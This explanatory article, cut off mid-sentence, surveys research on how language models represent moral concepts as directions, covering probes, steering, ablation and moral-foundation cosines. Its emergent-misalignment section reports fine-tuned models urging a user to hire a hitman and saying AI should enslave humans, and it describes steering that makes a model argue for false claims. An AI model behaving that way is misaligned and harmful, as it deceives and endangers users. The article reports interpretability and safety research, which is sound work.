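# The geometry of moral and normative concepts inside language models

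## How a concept is located inside a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into long lists of numbers, transform those lists many times, and then predict the next word. The geometry of moral and normative concepts is the study of where ideas such as harm, fairness, honesty and permission are located in the space of these numbers, and how they are positioned relative to one another. It is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's output from its internal workings.

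Researchers want to locate moral concepts inside language models partly for practical reasons. If a quantity inside the model rises whenever a text describes harm, engineers could track it to monitor the model, or alter it to change the model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether there is one such quantity, several, or none, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measure.

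### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers that one can also picture as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe two steps within each layer. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block then processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on:

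$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attention}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{Feedforward}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that token's stored vector, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer only adds to the vector at each position, so the running vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model examined in *How Language Models Organize and Structure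 Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence yields 160 activations. To say where a concept is located, a researcher has to choose among these activations.

Some researchers take the activation at the last token of a sentence and others average over all tokens, and this choice affects the results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The last token worked best for detecting sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, where the contrasting replies differed mainly in their final word. Averaging worked best for detecting high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread throughout the text.

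The individual numbers in an activation usually mean nothing by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space, which can involve all 2,048 coordinates at once.

### The linear representation hypothesis

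The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. It grew out of work on word vectors in 2013, when researchers noticed that the arrow from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the arrow from "man" to "woman", as though one fixed step changed a word's gender. The evidence was more mixed than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on an early analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

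"Harm is a direction" can mean at least three things, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes. The first is that the differences between matched pairs (the same sentence with and without harm) all point the same way. The second is that a weighted sum of the activation's numbers predicts whether harm is present. The third is that adding a particular vector makes the output more harm-related without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues prove that the three correspond under certain conditions, but only for the model's final layer, and most moral directions come from middle layers.

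The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models place around a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues propose stating each claim for a specific model, layer, concept and dataset, and saying whether it concerns the formation of a representation (the information is there in linear form) or its use (later computation depends on it).

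*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers an explanation for why concepts would be linear. It proves, in a simplified mathematical model of text, that learning the probabilities of next words produces linear structure, whatever the architecture. This explanation again covers the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch an open problem.

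### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe starts from two sets of texts, one that has the concept and one that lacks it. A researcher runs both through the model, collects the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives the difference-in-means vector, and dividing it by its length gives a direction:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

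Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, build their moral directions this way. To score a new text, one takes its projection, the signed distance it reaches along the direction:

$$s = u \cdot h$$

A linear probe reaches a direction by a different route. It is a small classifier with a weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant $b$:

$$p(\text{concept present}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

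Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels, and the direction is then $w$ scaled to length one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference-in-means vector depends only on the centres of the two groups, while the probe's training takes every example into account, so the probe can separate groups that the difference-in-means vector separates poorly.

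To compare two directions, researchers compute the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u_1,u_2) = \frac{u_1 \cdot u_2}{\lVert u_1\rVert\,\lVert u_2\rVert}$$

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposites.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful sentences have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The harmful average is (4, 1), the harmless average is (1, 2), and the difference is (3, −1). Dividing the difference by its length, √10 or about 3.16, gives a unit direction of about (0.95, −0.32).

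A new sentence has coordinates (4,0). Its projection is 4 × 0.95 + 0 × (−0.32), or about 3.8. The midpoint between the two averages, (2.5,1.5), projects to 1.9, so the new sentence falls well on the harmful side.

Now suppose that sentiment, from pleasant to unpleasant tone, runs along (1,0). The cosine between sentiment and the "harm" direction is then 0.95. A gloomy but harmless weather report at (4,2) would project to 3.2 on the "harm" direction and be classified as harmful. This problem doesn't show up in the four training sentences, because the harmful ones are also the unpleasant ones. Detecting it would require sentences that are harmful but pleasant in tone, or unpleasant but harmless.

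A probe would do no better here. Marks and Tegmark (2023) note in *The Geometry of Truth* that when the data are cleanly separable, logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, settles on the boundary with the widest margin. For these four points, that boundary is the vertical line where the first coordinate equals 2, so the probe's direction is (1,0), which is the sentiment axis. Both methods sort the training sentences perfectly, but their directions differ by about 18 degrees, and we can't tell from the data which is closer to harm.

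In real models, a probe and a difference in means can find nearly the same direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, using movie-review sentences built from a template. The cosine between the two methods' directions was 0.99, while the cosine between either one and a random direction was less than 0.01.

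A real activation also has more room than the example suggests. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size, so a cosine of 0.2 between two moral directions is far above chance, though it looks small. A cosine near zero is poor evidence that a model represents two concepts separately in any meaningful way, since random directions would produce the same figure.

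The direction a probe finds may be noisy because the datasets are often small. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes with 2,049 adjustable numbers on 64 examples per moral category. With so many more numbers than examples, many different weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, so a probe can be accurate even if its direction is unstable. Reblitz-Richardson therefore redrew the training pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and counted a direction as stable if its average cosine with the original exceeded 0.8.

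A cosine also depends on the units of each coordinate. If the second coordinate in the example used a scale three times finer, the difference would become (3,−3) and its cosine with sentiment would drop from 0.95 to 0.71, though the sentences would be the same. Park and colleagues show that training doesn't fix the scale at a model's final layer, because one can stretch the space there, adjust the stored word vectors to compensate, and get the same predictions. They propose measuring angles so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a difference of activations and a set of probe weights change differently under such a stretch, so comparing the two by cosine presupposes a choice of scale. This is mostly a minor concern when a study compares directions of the same kind from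 the same layer of the same model, but it matters a good deal when someone compares raw cosines across models.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Projections and probes are forms of decoding. A probe that succeeds on new texts shows that the activation contains enough information to recover the label. Ferrando and colleagues stress that even high accuracy is not evidence that the model uses this information. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, such as particular words.

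To find out whether a direction matters, researchers intervene while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha u, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. In the example, steering the harmless sentence at (1,1) with $\alpha = 2$ moves it to about (2.9,0.4). Its projection rises from 0.6 to 2.6, past the midpoint.

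Ablation turns the two harmful sentences into (0.6,1.8) and (0.8,2.4), and the harmless ones into (0.4,1.2) and (1,3). Both groups now average (0.7,2.1), and no straight line separates them. The first coordinate, which carried sentiment, used to range from 1 to 5 and now ranges from 0.4 to 1, so removing "harm" has also removed most of the sentiment. Because of this entanglement, a researcher who sees the model's behaviour change after an ablation cannot tell from that change alone which of the two concepts was responsible.

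Ablation is the better test of whether a model normally relies on a direction. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction in a model classifying movie reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating the direction only at commas caused a 36% loss, so the model had been collecting the sentiment of clauses at commas, which have no sentiment of their own. An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the activation.

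Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but directions that detect a concept equally well may differ sharply in how much they change the output. Marks and Tegmark built truth directions from statements about cities and added them to activations for false statements about Spanish words. They measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the false statement like a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression probe 0.13, although both were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55.

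The same experiment shows that a successful intervention does not prove what a direction means. Marks and Tegmark also built a direction from non-factual text whose last word was either likely or unlikely. This direction had nothing to do with truth, and it did badly as a truth classifier on several datasets. Adding it to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations still produced a score of 0.70. They tentatively suggest that this happened because the true statements in the test set were also the more probable ones.

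Bajwa and Poesio found two more differences between detecting a concept and steering with it. In their 32-layer model, layers 19 and 20 were best for detecting sycophancy and high stakes, while steering worked best at layers 6 to 10. Steering can also change a model's judgements without much changing its replies. A strong push along the high-stakes direction moved the model's yes-or-no judgement of unfamiliar conversations by 1.34 times the normal gap between low and high stakes. The same push barely changed the replies it wrote. A second model rated how strongly they showed the behaviour at 2.4 out of 10, up from 1.7. This distinction is important for moral concepts because "steering worked" might mean that the model now calls an act wrong, or that it now acts differently.

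### When one direction is not enough

Some concepts may need several directions at once. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, such as a plane. To project onto a subspace or ablate it, one repeats the operation for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied 11 models on six scientific topics and found that the information about meaning consistently lay in subspaces with few dimensions. A subspace can also contain a curve. The circle of weekdays, for example, lies within a plane, though no single direction gives the order of the days.

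All the methods so far need someone to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. The motivation for them is superposition, the idea that a model packs more concepts into its activations than there are dimensions, which works tolerably well if only a few concepts are active at any moment. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions:

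$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i |f_i(h)|$, that drives most of the $f_i$ to zero. People then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most. Yu and colleagues combine the two approaches by taking a moral direction from labelled examples and picking out the features whose $d_i$ have the highest cosine similarity with it. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that the remaining reconstruction error shifts a model's predictions much more than random noise does, so a list of features doesn't cover everything a model represents.

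### Sorting moral content

How well a direction captures a concept depends on the labels used to find it. Lee and colleagues studied a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead. The model had encoded this information linearly all along, but the researchers had first tried labels that didn't match the encoding.

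Most studies of moral content use one of two existing sets of labels. One set comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care or betrayal for loyalty. The theory's proponents group care and fairness as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups together. Yu and colleagues note that a rival school of psychologists thinks nearly all moral judgement reduces to perceived harm.

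ETHICS, a machine learning benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, takes its categories mostly from moral philosophy. Its five parts cover justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In the virtue part, a model judges whether a character trait fits a described scene, while in the utilitarian part it judges which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. A direction derived from the utilitarian part should therefore overlap with sentiment almost by construction.

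The comparison texts matter as much as the categories. Reblitz-Richardson contrasts sentences about each foundation with matched neutral sentences. Yu and colleagues contrast each foundation with the other foundations, or with breaches of social convention. Suppose the average activation for foundation $k$ is $n + g + s_k$, where $n$ is the average for neutral text, $g$ is what all moral text adds, and $s_k$ is what that foundation adds on top. Subtracting the neutral average leaves $g + s_k$, so every direction contains $g$ and the cosines between directions tend to be positive. Subtracting the average of the other foundations cancels $g$. If there are five foundations and their $s_k$ are equally long and at right angles to each other, the cosines are then −0.25. One study could therefore find a large shared component and another find none in the same model, with both correct, because they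 used different comparison texts.

Researchers disagree about how moral concepts are laid out inside language models. Some argue that moral content varies mainly along a single axis from good to bad. Others argue that each kind of moral concern has its own direction, and that these directions share a component. A third view is that moral concepts fill subspaces or follow curves, which a set of separate directions describes poorly. Sceptics argue that much of the apparent geometry is an artefact of wording and would change if the same moral content were phrased differently.

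## The case for one general good–bad dimension

The simplest of these views is that a language model has one internal scale running from bad to good. Cruelty, cheating and lying all fall towards the bad end, and the differences between them matter little to the model's evaluations. If this is right, a direction found with one kind of evaluation should work for others, and pushing the model's activations along it should shift all its evaluations together. Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way should also make it behave badly elsewhere. Researchers have reported all of these effects, though most of the effects have other explanations too.

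### The moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a "moral direction" in BERT, an early transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into question templates to make questions such as "Should I lie?". They then computed a vector for each question, using a version of BERT adapted to produce one vector per sentence, and averaged each verb's vectors over the templates.

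They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. For vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with average $\bar h$, the first principal component is

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(w \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

The variance that $w_1$ explains is the share of the total spread that lies along it. Unlike a difference in means, this method uses no labels, so the calculation doesn't guarantee that $w_1$ has anything to do with morality. In BERT, the first component explained 25.64% of the variance and separated the verbs into dos and don'ts.

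A phrase's projection on this component served as its moral score. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. They also reflected some context. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4. Schramowski and colleagues also tested the direction on 966 sentence pairs from the commonsense part of ETHICS, in which a small change of wording makes an act right or wrong. It identified the better act in 84% of pairs. They also used BERT's scores to block words while another model, GPT-2, generated text. On prompts that contained toxic language, this reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 31%.

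Some of the misses are odd. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, though the online participants gave it 0.8, and "eating humans" scored slightly lower, at −0.7. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1.

The first component depends heavily on which verbs are used. Schramowski and colleagues had picked positive, neutral and negative verbs based on earlier work. When they drew verbs at random instead, the first component explained 14.73% of the variance on average, and its correlation with human ratings was moderate or absent. So good versus bad is not the main way in which BERT's vectors for actions differ, unless the actions are selected to differ mostly in that respect. Similarly, any axis found by principal component analysis is dominant among the texts the researchers chose, and may not be dominant in others.

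### The Valence-Assent Axis

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for a single axis. Lu and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open 48-layer model from Alibaba. They gave it 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." In one format the model answered A to support the statement or B to oppose it, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They ran principal component analysis at every layer on the activations at the last token before the answer. They defined the axis using 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model's answers were split about evenly between support and opposition.

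The first components from the two formats were most similar at layer 28, where their vectors correlated at 0.761. At that layer, the first component from the A-or-B format explained 26.3% of the variance, and projections onto it correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision. No other component reached a correlation of 0.3 with the decision.

Lu and colleagues next built two comparison axes. They derived a valence axis from activations recorded while the model classified single words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative, and a truth axis from activations recorded while it marked claims about alphabetical order ("'a' comes before 'b'") as right or wrong. They then projected each task's activations onto that task's own axis and onto the judgement axis. The two sets of projections correlated at 0.964 for valence and 0.995 for truth. For simple sums, such as "1+2=4", the correlation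 was 0.988. Because the judgement axis seemed to cover both what is good and what the model accepts as true, they named it the Valence-Assent Axis.

Steering along the axis at layer 28 made the model rate news headlines as more positive or more negative, although no headlines were used to find the axis. More surprisingly, when Lu and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning about a factual claim before answering, steering it away from the correct answer often changed the reasoning to fit. Asked whether toads are frogs, the model emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". In some alphabetical cases, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by asserting that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues estimated that full-strength steering away from the truth multiplied the odds of a coherent but false argument,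 relative to a sound one, by about 11 in the alphabetical task and 19 in the factual one.

The effect extended to open-ended argument. When asked to critically evaluate 30 debatable statements, the steered model moved from opposing them to supporting them, in its arguments as well as its conclusions. Two thirds of the arguments were still sound at the strongest steering towards opposition, but only 37% were at the strongest steering towards support. Part of this gap may arise because eight of the statements are conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, and have no sound arguments in their favor.

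Lu and colleagues repeated the work on seven more models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. All eight models had middle layers where the two answer formats agreed, with correlations of at least 0.70. In all eight, steering shifted value and sentiment judgements and increased coherent false arguments about facts. The alphabetical reasoning test covered only four models, because the other four were below 80% accuracy without steering. Five of the eight belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so the eight results are not independent. All eight had also been post-trained, which leaves open whether base models have the axis.

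### Why correlated projections do not make one axis

The judgement axis and the truth axis are different vectors, despite the correlation of 0.995. In the study's supplement, a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison gives the judgement axis a correlation of 0.640 with the truth axis and 0.556 with the valence axis. If the coordinates average near zero, these correlations closely approximate cosines, which would put the judgement axis about 50 degrees from the truth axis and 56 degrees from the valence axis.

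A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a task's activations form two clusters, at (10, 0) for favourable answers and (−10, 0) for unfavourable ones, with a spread of about 1 in the second coordinate. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 53 degrees apart, but favourable texts project to about 10 on the first direction and 6 on the second, and unfavourable texts to about −10 and −6. The spread in the second coordinate changes these values only slightly, so the projections onto the two directions correlate at 0.99.

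More generally, let $b$ be the first principal component of the texts and $a$ another direction, with cosine $c$ between them. Let $r$ be the variance along the part of $a$ that is perpendicular to $b$, as a fraction of the variance along $b$. Then, for positive $c$,

$$\text{corr}(a\cdot h,\; b\cdot h) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)\,r}}$$

If $r$ is small, the correlation is close to 1 unless $c$ is close to 0. With $c = 0.64$, an $r$ of 0.7% gives a correlation of 0.995. With $c = 0.556$, an $r$ of about 3% gives 0.964. In a space of thousands of dimensions, most directions have far less variance than the first component, so values of $r$ this small are unremarkable.

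The vector similarities are well above chance, which is a cosine of about 0.014 for this model's 5,120-number activations, so the tasks do share something. But at a cosine of 0.64, about 60% of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector, and at 0.556 about 70% is. The similarity also varies between models, from 0.33 to 0.68 for valence and from 0.38 to 0.80 for truth. Separate directions with a common part fit these numbers at least as well as a single axis does.

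Steering experiments can't distinguish one general good–bad axis from two overlapping ones either. Moving an activation along one axis also moves it along any axis that overlaps with it, so both cases could produce the same cross-task effects.

### Goodness or the coming answer

The shared part of these axes may encode the answer the model is about to give, regardless of how it evaluates the act or statement. Every task that Lu and colleagues used to derive an axis ends in a favourable or an unfavourable answer (support or oppose, positive or negative, right or wrong), and they took the activations from the token just before that answer.

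The model answered with A and B in one format, digits in another, and M and N for headlines, so the axis isn't tied to particular output tokens. In another test, the model chose between two words with almost no context. Steering changed its choice within loaded pairs, such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs, such as "banana" and "apple". The order of the options was balanced, so a general preference for one position can't explain this difference. However, the 80 loaded pairs mix "moral/immoral" with "true/false", "support/oppose" and "efficient/inefficient", and the main result is a single slope for all of them, which doesn't show whether the effect differs between these kinds of pairs.

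The experiments lack a control with reversed prompts. A always means support, M always means positive, and 9 is always the favourable end. A question such as "Is this act wrong?" would separate assent from goodness, since answering "yes" agrees with the question but condemns the act. The open-ended task includes statements such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", where agreeing means taking an unfavourable view of unpaid internships. The positive push moved the model towards agreement on average, which suggests assent more than goodness, but an average over 30 statements can't show what happened to the ones that condemn something.

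The supplement gives firmer evidence from the alphabetical claims, where the model's answer and the truth can differ. Lu and colleagues measured how well scores on the axis predicted the model's answer and how well they predicted the truth. They used the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the truth | Model's accuracy |
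|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.000 | 0.706 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.999 | 0.719 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.000 | 0.990 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.938 | 0.999 | 78% |

In Gemma and the smallest Qwen model, the scores follow the model's answer much more closely than the facts. The main 14-billion-parameter model is nearly always right, so its scores can't show which of the two they follow. In the largest model, the scores follow the facts more closely than the answer, which we would not expect if the axis tracked only the answer. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent, and expect it to have little influence on plain calculation, such as 3 + 8, where the model has no claim to accept or reject.

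Steering changed the argument the model wrote before its answer, which counts against the narrowest version of the objection, that the axis only prepares the last word. But steering didn't always change the argument. In one sample, at 80% of full strength, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote that "house" comes before "ice" and then marked the opposite claim as right. Overall, the study gives good evidence for a widely shared direction of agreement. It remains unclear whether that direction also ranks acts from bad to good, because none of the tasks used to derive an axis sets approval against agreement.

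### Emergent misalignment

Another line of evidence avoids this problem because nobody asks the model for a verdict. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. It told a user fed up with a husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. Such answers made up 20% of its replies to a selected set of questions, compared with none from the original model. The researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

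Betley and colleagues infer from their controls that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just the insecure code. Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. They also produced the effect in a base model, so post-training isn't necessary for it.

A general good–bad dimension would explain this. If a model can easily learn to write bad code by moving towards the bad end of that dimension, the rest of its behaviour will move too. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found support for this. According to the summary in Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), separately fine-tuned models had developed similar misalignment directions, and interventions taken from one model suppressed the bad behaviour in another. To look for shared components,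 Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They then ranked each version's attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) by their contribution to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Restoring the original output of each version's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 39–51% to 11–23%, though the test used only nine prompts.

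A model can also learn to represent bad medical advice without learning general badness. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update from Soligo's team, describes training models on bad medical advice with a penalty for changing their behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. A later paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one, so general badness seems easier to learn.

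In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the structure exists before any harmful training, using the same model as Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the speaker's supposed character. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and found a four-dimensional subspace for each. On a measure where 1 means identical, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

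Three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a random baseline. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared subspace to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Removing the shared subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

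This is strong evidence, from one model, that something general exists in advance, but weaker evidence that it is a good–bad axis. The structure has several dimensions, and Nadaf found it by varying who was speaking, not how good an act was. Removing it during training also eliminated the narrow bad advice, so the model may just have lost the ability to play a bad character. Nadaf also found that the first training step on ordinary friendly chat would push the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on insecure code, which directly contradicts the simple account.

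A stock character might explain the spread of misalignment as well as a moral scale does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In their main comparison, the increase in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, and steering along it could induce or suppress misalignment. This looks like a single axis, but several of the other nine features they kept concern sarcasm or satire, and different features led to different misconduct. The toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature produced factual errors. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026),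 in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

The breadth of the effect also depends on details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but most of this quick recovery disappeared when the researchers evened out response lengths. It finds only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides more support for a shared structure. It finds moderate to high overlap between activation changes on training and evaluation prompts, even though the misalignment spreads unevenly across questions.

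The best measurement of how general the spread is uses behaviour alone. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured changes in eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and abusive content. One component explained 77.5% of the variation, and all eight kinds rose together along it. On a scale from 1 (all eight change together) to 8 (they vary independently), the result was 1.63. This figure needs careful interpretation because Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average effect. That leaves mostly differences between models, and a common component will appear if some models are easier to corrupt than others. Two kinds of misconduct also varied partly separately from the rest. A second component, with 9.8% of the variation, was mainly deception, and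 a third, with 4.1%, was mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

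## The case for separate moral directions that share a part

A second view is that care, fairness, loyalty and the other moral concerns each have their own direction in activation space, but that these directions partly align because they share a component. A probe for harm would then respond somewhat to betrayal, though less than a probe for betrayal would. Some of the evidence for a single scale also fits this view, since Lu and colleagues' axes for judgement, truth and valence overlap but are far from identical. The most direct evidence comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who measured the angles between the directions for six moral foundations in three models.

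### Six probes and three possible outcomes

All three are open base models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 7B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers has 64 small feedforward networks and sends each token through eight of them, so the model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token.

For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. One sentence in each pair concerns the foundation, and the other is neutral but has the same structure, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The pairs come from a companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentences from hand-written examples, and automatic checks filtered the results. Reblitz-Richardson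 averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens and trained a separate probe for each foundation at each layer.

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three ways the six directions could relate to each other. In a collapse, they nearly coincide, with an average cosine above 0.95, so the probes detect that a text is moral but not which kind of moral concern it raises. In isolation, they are at right angles, with an average cosine near 0. In integration, they are distinct but overlap, and the pattern of overlaps reflects relationships known from moral psychology.

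Every probe in the smaller OLMo-2 model reached 100% accuracy on the test sentences in at least one layer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because each test set has only 16 sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The sentences in a pair also differ mainly in one loaded word. In the companion paper, Reblitz-Richardson found that a classifier that only counts words gets 86% right on the pooled pairs. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the usual check of holding out every pair that contains a given word.

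The angles are more informative. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine among the 15 pairs of foundations lies between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer. The range is 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE and 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B. Layer 7 of the smallest model is typical, with an average of 0.26:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
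| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

All 15 cosines are positive and none is close to 1, so the foundations have separate directions that partly overlap.

### The size of the shared part

The cosines in the table are similar enough that we can treat them all as equal to one number, $c$. Each direction then splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

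$$u_i = \sqrt{c}\,m + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_i$$

Here $m$ is a unit vector for the shared part, $e_i$ is a unit vector for the part specific to foundation $i$, and $m$ and all the $e_i$ are at right angles to one another. For two different foundations, $u_i \cdot u_j$ therefore equals $c$, as required. With $c = 0.26$, the shared part accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length and the foundation's own part for 74%. The cosine between each direction and $m$ is $\sqrt{0.26}$, or about 0.51, so the angle between them is about 59 degrees.

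The first principal component of the six directions should then hold

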